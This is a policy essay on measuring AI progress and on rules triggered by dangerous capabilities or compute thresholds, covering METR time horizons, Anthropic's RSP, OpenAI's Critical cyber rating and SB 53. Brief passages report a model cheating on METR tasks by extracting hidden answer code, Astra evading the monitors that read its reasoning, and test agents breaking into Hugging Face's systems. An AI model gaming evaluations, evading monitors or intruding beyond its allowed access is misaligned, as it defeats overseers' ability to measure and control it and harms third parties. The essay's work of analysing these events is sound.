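Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar test in public on 14 January 2026. Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours. The long-run trend alone implied a little under 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. In May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at more than 15 hours. However, people who expected very fast progress had been wrong the year before. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that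 models would reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached less than half of that on either suite.

For later models, the measurements became much harder to use. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. For that date, seven-month doubling would give about 10 hours and four-month doubling about 22, so the rule for scoring cheats determines which trend the model appears to support. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of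 the art, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It is sensible to use the trend to judge one model, but that model can't then be used as evidence for the trend.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure, which is a fair account of the year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Because the tasks have changed, the new estimates do not belong in the same series as those in the table.

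A different measure also suggests that progress has not slowed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate covers one company, and METR was unsure what caused the acceleration.

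### How long a slowdown takes to appear

If the doubling time suddenly lengthened from four months to eight, and single releases scattered around the trend by about one doubling, the slowdown would take eight months to produce a shortfall even as large as the ordinary scatter of one release. Both figures are illustrative, but the scatter is realistic, since METR's estimates for the three models released in February and March 2026 range from 5.7 to 12.0 hours. After m months, the old trend would have brought m/4 doublings and the new one would bring m/8, leaving a shortfall of m/8 doublings, which reaches one doubling at eight months.

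A single model would have to come out 16 months after the change to fall short of the earlier trend by twice the scatter. Fitting a line through many releases can detect the change sooner. With one frontier release a month, independent errors and an exactly known earlier trend, the change in slope would be twice its standard error after about nine months. Real data are messier, so nine months is optimistic.

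In the meantime, single releases can easily cause false alarms. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes on the older suite, only 18% above that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. Those two models alone would imply a doubling time of more than a year. METR still called the result on trend, which was right because the interval around the estimate ran from 75 to 350 minutes. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 the same month, and METR's estimate for it on the same suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies a doubling time of just over three months since GPT-5.

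In August 2025, GPT-5's place on the trend line was good evidence that no large slowdown had begun by, say, the middle of 2024, but poor evidence about a slowdown that might have started in spring 2025. Supporters of trend-based policy could fairly tell sceptics that the data did not show a stall, but they could not use them to rule out the start of one.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

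Lewis raises a more basic problem than noise, arguing that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, one cannot say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The relative size of the improvements between GPT generations depends on the scale used, and the test results don't establish which scale gives the true size. Measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 27 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Measured in doublings, it is slightly smaller. On an early version of Epoch AI's index, it was possibly twice as large.

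Measuring capability in hours leads to odd conclusions. METR's time-horizon estimate rises from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update, after less than three months, would be a larger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis thinks the exponential growth may reflect people more than AI, because the time a person needs increases very rapidly as a task gets harder for them. A model's raw score on METR's tasks rises in a roughly straight line, and each extra six percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon.

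The index has a similar problem. The logistic function in Epoch AI's formula determines how many units separate a score of 27% from one of 88%, but a different S-shaped function, or even a straight line, can fit the scores about as well. Lewis grants that changing the function would not alter the broad picture. The larger assumption is that the same shape holds for every benchmark. Without it, the scores determine little more than the ranking. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage, has a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that equal reductions in it bring equal gains in ability.

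The time horizon and the index both show growth speeding up in 2024, but Lewis suggests that they share a flaw. METR joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones with many steps, and long tasks magnify small gains in reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and at 98% per step it completes 67%. Progress at a constant rate could therefore look faster once models reached the long tasks. At about the same time, benchmark developers turned to mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the strengths of the new reasoning models. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive" and accepts that a real acceleration would produce the same pattern. Still, it is a reason to be careful about preferring a doubling time of four months to one of seven based on 2024 data. The flaw can't easily explain the growth since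 August 2025, because GPT-5 had already passed the point where the two sets of tasks join.

A defender of METR can accept most of this and still keep the doubling time as a claim about the length of a certain kind of task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested. Otherwise, the claim that task length has been doubling every few months seems sound. Inferring how fast AI is improving in general also requires a view on how much improvement each doubling represents.

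### Passing tests and doing the work

Automatic scoring misses much of what makes work useful. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports METR's finding that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Lewis contrasts the time horizon's rise from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026 with METR's studies of working programmers. In those studies, AI went from making programmers about 20% slower to making them perhaps 20% faster, with many caveats.

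Top-ranked models still fall short on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

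A constant gap delays the trend without changing its slope. If a model does usable work only on tasks a quarter as long as its measured horizon, and that horizon doubles every four months, usable work runs eight months behind the published curve. The sceptic has a better case if the gap is widening, and reinforcement learning could widen it. It works best where a computer can check the answer, so training may improve what the tests check faster than it improves the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is what we would expect if that were happening, though one model is weak evidence.

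For rules on catastrophic risk, the gap between test scores and real-world ability depends on the danger. Tests that a computer can score may track offensive cyber ability rather well, because an attack on a computer network either gets in or doesn't, and an attacker has no reason to care whether the code follows a project's conventions. Such tests are a worse guide to whether AI can run a research programme, which requires choosing questions as well as answering them.

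### Running out of hard tasks

A time horizon can be any length, but METR's suite has too few long tasks to measure the longest ones reliably. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In February 2026, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. *How to game the METR plot* had earlier criticized the suite for having only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025.

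With so few hard tasks, the fitted curve depends on odd details. Lewis points out that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. The change makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Cheating also makes the results on long tasks less reliable. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours that had counted as successes and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

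A saturated suite can't give legislators a useful upper limit on what a model can do, as the interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6 shows. It also makes continued growth look like a plateau, as MMLU did for GPT-5. If the curve flattens near the top of a suite, it is sensible to find harder tasks before announcing a slowdown.

### Levels and rates

Lewis's argument mostly doesn't affect how models rank. If one model beats another on a wide range of tasks, it is probably more capable, even if no one can say by how much. A measured trend can therefore help show whether models have reached a given level, and this takes fewer assumptions than estimating how fast they are improving. For example, an evaluator can say that a model does at least as well as Mythos Preview on a set of cyberattack tasks without knowing whether the last doubling was as large a gain in capability as the one before.

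A capability level needs a stated reliability, because the measured order of models can change with the reliability chosen. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.0 hours against 6.4, but at 80% reliability Gemini leads, with about 90 minutes against 70. The intervals overlap in both cases, so the true order is uncertain. The relevant reliability also depends on the question. Someone assessing whether a model could ever succeed at an attack would look at its best attempts, while someone assessing whether a company could hand over work without checking it would ask for much more than 80%.

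Hours are also a poor unit for stating the level, because any error in timing people affects the result. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between individuals would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A rule that applied at three hours would have exempted GPT-5 when measured on METR's original suite but covered it when measured on Time Horizon 1.1. Stating the level as a list of named tasks, or by comparison with an existing model on the same tests, avoids most of these problems.

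The rate is still useful for planning. Going from Opus 4.6's 12-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks takes about three doublings, or roughly 12 months at the four-month rate and 21 months at the seven-month rate. A legislator who waits for a model to pass the tests doesn't have to predict which date is right, but someone has to write the 100-hour tests before the earlier date.

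## Rules triggered by dangerous capabilities

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". It ties a developer's duties to what a model can do, so nobody has to forecast when models will gain that capability. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed voluntary commitments of this kind.

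### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that gave every user an expert's help would remove the protection that comes from the expertise being rare. Karnofsky's rule for this case has a trigger, a test, required safeguards and a consequence if the safeguards are missing.

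The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. He imagines this person having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Without such details, evaluators could agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether it had reached the trigger.

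An ideal test would be to give amateurs the model and see whether they could make the weapon, but nobody could do this responsibly. Researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty and a control group that works without the model, but such studies are slow and expensive. Most developers rely on quicker tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers these badly is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur, which is harder, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to. For this reason Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes pairing each trigger with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run. If a model passes it, no other practical test could offer reassurance, and he thinks the developer should arguably act as if the model may well have the capability.

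The safeguards deal with misuse and theft. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. It must store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

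If a developer can't provide these safeguards, it should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this means, in practice, pausing development when tests suggest the trigger is near. Developers can leave a buffer by applying the safeguards before the capability is clearly present.

Karnofsky wants triggers only for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard enough to need advance preparation, since developers can adopt easy ones straight away. Fraud is a doubtful candidate, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first incidents. His six proposed triggers include much cheaper persuasion, a large boost to cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

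### Why a sceptic could accept the rule

In 2024 Transformer used the idea to answer politicians and executives who wanted "evidence-based" AI policy and opposed rules against dangers that nobody had yet observed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies or legislators can describe a dangerous capability before any model has it.
2. Tests can show that a model has the capability, or is close to it, in time for the developer to add safeguards.
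3. The costly duties apply only once there is such evidence.
4. So if the capability never appears, the costly duties never apply, and if it does appear, the safeguards will be in place.
5. So people who disagree about the pace of AI progress can support the same rule.

A rule triggered by a dangerous capability does not depend on whether GPT-5 was a good model or whether progress has stalled. Karnofsky calls the rule an appealing compromise, because people who think the capability will arrive very late or never would expect the rule to "amount to little beyond running evaluations".

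Even if the trigger is never reached, Transformer notes, someone has to write the plan and developers have to run those evaluations regularly. Testing takes skill, because a model that fails may succeed with better prompts or tools, so evaluators have to work hard to get its best performance. Anthropic originally required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. It also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. If progress slowed, growth in effective compute would trigger tests less often, but the scheduled tests would still take place every six months.

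Because of these costs, the agreement has a limit. Let F be the cost of planning and testing, S the cost of the safeguards if the trigger fires, B the expected harm that the safeguards prevent if the model really is dangerous, and p the probability that a dangerous model appears. With perfect tests, the rule is worth having if

p × (B − S) > F

Suppose, purely for illustration, that F is $100 million, S is $2 billion and B is $10 billion, a tenth of the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe. The rule pays off if p is above 1.25%. A sceptic who puts p at 5% should support the rule, but one who puts it at 0.5% can consistently oppose it.

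False alarms raise the break-even probability. It doubles to about 2.5% if the tests set off the trigger for 5% of harmless models, and rises to about 12% if they do so for half of them. Unreliable tests therefore weaken the case most for the people the argument is trying to persuade.

### Promises, company plans and adaptive laws

Transformer distinguished three ways to put if-then commitments into practice. Companies can adopt them voluntarily. A law can require each company to write its own commitments and keep them, as SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have done. Or a government can write the triggers itself and impose them on every company. Transformer favored the second approach. It cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a sign that companies under competitive pressure ignore voluntary promises, but thought too little was known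 about dangerous capabilities to fix particular triggers in law. Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments first, then industry standards and outside audits, and regulation perhaps two years later, based on what had worked.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, calls on legislators to write the triggers into law now. Skladany argues that voluntary commitments are insufficient because they don't cover every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies decide how much safety is enough. An adaptive law would set out different rules for different futures, and events would determine which applied. Few of the rules would take effect immediately. Some would start at a set point, while others would tighten gradually as models became more powerful. For example, a law could ban companies from linking AI models that design biological agents to robots that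 make them, once the technology had passed a certain point. Skladany would apply the same method to AI's social effects, with extra unemployment benefits if jobs disappear and better sick leave if jobs multiply.

A developer can't rewrite a statute when it becomes inconvenient, which is an advantage over a company's own plan. But a legislature has to specify the test, which is difficult. In one of Skladany's examples, the rule applies once a model reaches "a predetermined AI benchmark". A statute that named METR's current suite of tasks would have been out of date within weeks, because models nearly saturated it that quickly. Skladany points out that legislators can always amend an adaptive law, but he also says that such laws would give developers stability, which frequent amendments would reduce. A statute would probably work better if it defined the capability and let an agency choose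 and replace the tests.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was mainly for models that might help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 for some of its models.

Anthropic then used classifiers, separate AI systems that check prompts and answers, to block dangerous content, with exemptions for trusted users. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, discusses this work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions,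 without something very like this rule. The work needed help from many teams that had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. But he is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort, and worries that the focus on stolen weights drew attention away from more ordinary security problems. Anthropic (2026) describes the overall cost to the company as reasonable.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not shown that its models were dangerous, and more than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. This conflicts with premise 3, at least as Transformer put it, since burdensome duties applied before there was evidence that they were needed. A sceptic could fairly complain that they had agreed to a rule for dangerous models but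 got one for models that nobody could show to be safe. Someone who worries about catastrophe would answer that a buffer is supposed to work this way, and that waiting for proof could mean waiting until an attack happens. Both positions are reasonable, but agreeing to the rule is then no longer a negligible concession for the sceptic.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. In April 2025 OpenAI had not decided what safeguards such a model would need, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

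On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

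The large run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The trigger did not cause all of the delay. The two-week pause followed an incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The trigger itself led to stricter isolation and monitoring of Astra, a pause in work that did not meet the new standards, and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

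OpenAI continued some training of Astra under the new controls, so it did not halt development completely. It could argue that it had to stop only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had specified them for the work it allowed to continue. The framework's wording permits that reading. OpenAI's own leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a board committee.

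OpenAI's published results give some idea of what it accepted. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide further protection. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when testers told it to try. Those monitors were among the safeguards OpenAI had added for Astra.

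Independent evidence came in December. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network built with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the AI Security Institute's older simulated attack in only three of ten attempts.

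The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards. This was the right way to test for a capability trigger, which concerns what a model can do without safeguards, but it means the result can't show whether the safeguards work. Thesis9 notes two other limitations that affect the rating more directly. No security team was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, 12 successes out of 12 on a hardened network are good support for OpenAI's judgment.

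Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience. By then GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for three months. An outside test published after a model's release can confirm the company's rating but can't delay the release.

### Tests that can't rule a capability out

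Anthropic's testing of its models for biological weapons risk exposed a weakness in premise 2. The models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

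The problem extends beyond biology. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It did not have to rely on that judgment alone, because it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

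Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop being reassuring as models improved. Limit evals would help, but someone has to build and pay for them before they are needed. The problem is also less serious if AI improves slowly, because a laboratory trial can then finish while the model it tested is still the best available, and test designers have time to catch up. This makes the argument more persuasive to its intended audience, who expect a slowdown.

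A stall could also leave models inside the zone of ambiguity. Developers would then keep paying indefinitely for safeguards that no one had shown to be necessary. A sceptic might reasonably ask for the safeguards to lapse unless a harder test confirms the danger by a set date. Supporters of the safeguards would resist this while the harder tests remained inconclusive.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding much stronger proof before any duty applies can make that proof harder to obtain. Developers hold most of the relevant information and often have reasons not to record or share it. The paper cites standard legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. It also gives the example of Microsoft, which never published a report explaining what went wrong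 when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which covers how they go about it, for instance by requiring risk assessments. In their view, a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule produces the evidence. The same reasoning applies to capability triggers. A sceptic who accepts the trigger but refuses to require the tests has accepted a rule that may never apply, even if a dangerous model exists. Casper and colleagues call the downside of process rules practically negligible, but their example is registering a model with the government. The claim is less convincing for a laboratory trial that lasts months.

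### Thresholds that move

A developer that sets its own triggers can also change them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's incentive under its old policy not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, since reaching one would have led to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic faced pressures that could distort its risk assessments.

AI companies have loosened several of their commitments over time. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it exempted itself from protecting its models' weights against sophisticated insiders and called the revision minor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for removing persuasion from the dangers covered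 by its framework. Karnofsky had included persuasion among his six candidates four months earlier.

Any of these changes may have been right, because early thresholds were guesses and researchers have learned a lot since. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps only if the people who wrote it anticipated the future well. If they didn't, it can force a company to spend heavily on the wrong precautions and turn people against safety rules in general.

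Some advocates of a pause have proposed "retroactive if-then commitments", under which a developer would ask what it would have promised in, say, 2020, and then keep that promise. They argue that people in 2020 would have called for a pause if a model showed signs of deceiving its users, and that models have since shown such signs. The proposal guards against standards that slip a little with each new model. However, nobody wrote those promises in 2020, so each side could imagine the version that suits it. The proposal also gives a guess made with less knowledge more weight than a later judgment. A more workable rule would require developers to announce and explain any change to a threshold before they test the next model. They could still correct mistakes, but could not adjust the threshold to fit a result.

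### Triggers that come too late

Transformer's main reason for acting early was that legislation might take 24 months after a model had crossed a threshold. In 24 months, METR's time horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four. Writing the rule in advance removes the legislative delay, but developers still need time to build the safeguards.

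Developers may get little warning before they need new safeguards. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out Critical for the next one. Some safeguards would take far longer than that to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the trigger gives six months' warning, the developer has to stop for 18 months or break the rule. Karnofsky expected this problem at Anthropic, whose leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the expected security standard by then without pausing or doing something nearly as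 drastic.

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model can also miss accidents during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development for this reason, and a law with the same aim would have to as well.

### What version 3 changed, and the dispute over the law

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced much of that commitment:

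- Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.
- It no longer defines fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.
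- It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.
- It promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations: if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe.

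Anthropic's policy still includes the triggers, in a table of four capabilities. For the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the higher levels, its own plans fall short of what it recommends for developers. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers show that even the most powerful states could not misuse or steal their models. Its own plan for that level consists of ambitious security research, better records of its internal work, systematic checks on its models' behaviour and more public reporting.

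Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. In his 2024 primer, he allowed for escape clauses and warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Version 3 is good evidence that this warning was correct. Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July.

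The rewrite revived an argument about whether if-then commitments had been a mistaken political strategy. Critics said they had seen no movement towards such commitments in American state or federal law, and that nobody had worked out how to connect capability tests to government decisions. They thought safety advocates should have worked instead on measures that slow AI development directly, such as liability for harm or a moratorium on new data centres. Karnofsky replied that he had seen even less interest in deliberately slowing AI down. He also said that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contain significant elements of the idea, and that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding suitable safeguards had changed how companies behave.

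Karnofsky and the critics were partly talking about different things. Karnofsky is right about influence, because these laws push developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which a few companies had first done voluntarily. The critics seem right that no legislature has done what Skladany proposes, which is to name a dangerous capability and attach fixed duties to it. Under existing laws, companies mostly write their own triggers. This keeps the burden low for a sceptic, but it gives people who fear a catastrophe less than they were promised in premise 4, since a company may weaken its plans as a trigger approaches. However, Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate document, so version 3 did not by itself loosen them.

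The critics made an exception for thresholds based on training compute, which they thought were the only kind that had ever had much chance of becoming law. A regulator can apply a compute threshold without testing what a model can do.

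## Compute thresholds and what they bind

The argument that a conditional rule imposes little burden if AI stalls applies to compute thresholds as well as capability triggers. But a compute threshold measures how much compute a developer uses to train a model, and a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more.

### Counting the operations

Researchers usually estimate the pretraining compute of a language model with a short formula:

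training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 10^26. Training it on one trillion more tokens would bring the total just above 10^26.

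Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula then gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Reinforcement learning adds to the total. The model first generates attempts, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, and then trains on them, which takes the usual six. If the 500-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion tokens and trained on all of them, this stage would add 2 × 10^25 operations and bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^26. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover this model only if the law counted reinforcement learning.

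An outsider who doesn't know a model's size can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company has 25,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 10^19 operations a second, so they need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that a training run of this size cost around $70 million in mid-2024.

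### The thresholds in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must then notify the European Commission, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

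California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, whose definitions appear in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures and largely follows California's definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

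| Law | Threshold | Training that counts | What crossing it switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | All work to improve the model before release, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Notification, model testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
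| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Largely as in California | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours if revenue exceeds $500 million |

None of these laws counts the compute customers use to run a finished model. This omission matters more now that reasoning models give better answers when they have more time to work on a problem.

### Weak models above the line, strong models below it

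Compute and capability rise together over a wide enough range, but near a threshold compute is a poor guide to which of two models is stronger. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite probably taking less compute. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, which is more than ten times the estimate for DeepSeek's V3. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added little compute, yet R1 was far better than the Llama model at mathematics and science. The EU's presumption of systemic risk covers the Llama model but not R1.

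If AI progress is slow, whether a compute threshold takes effect depends on the reason. If companies run short of chips, electricity or money, fewer training runs will reach 10^26 operations and the reply holds. But Marcus and other critics of scaling argue that progress is slow because extra compute no longer improves models much. Companies that are slow to accept this will keep training larger models, and they will take on the full set of duties for each one, even if it is disappointing. Critics of scaling therefore have good reason to reject the promise that a compute threshold exempts harmless models.

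The opposite failure occurs if progress comes from better methods rather than bigger training runs, because models can then become dangerous without any developer crossing the threshold.

### Claude models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 and links to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which California also counts.

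Estimates of which models fall below the threshold are guesses. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thought Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fall below it and the larger Mythos and Fable models may not. If so, California's definition of a frontier model excludes Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon METR had measured when Anthropic released it in February.

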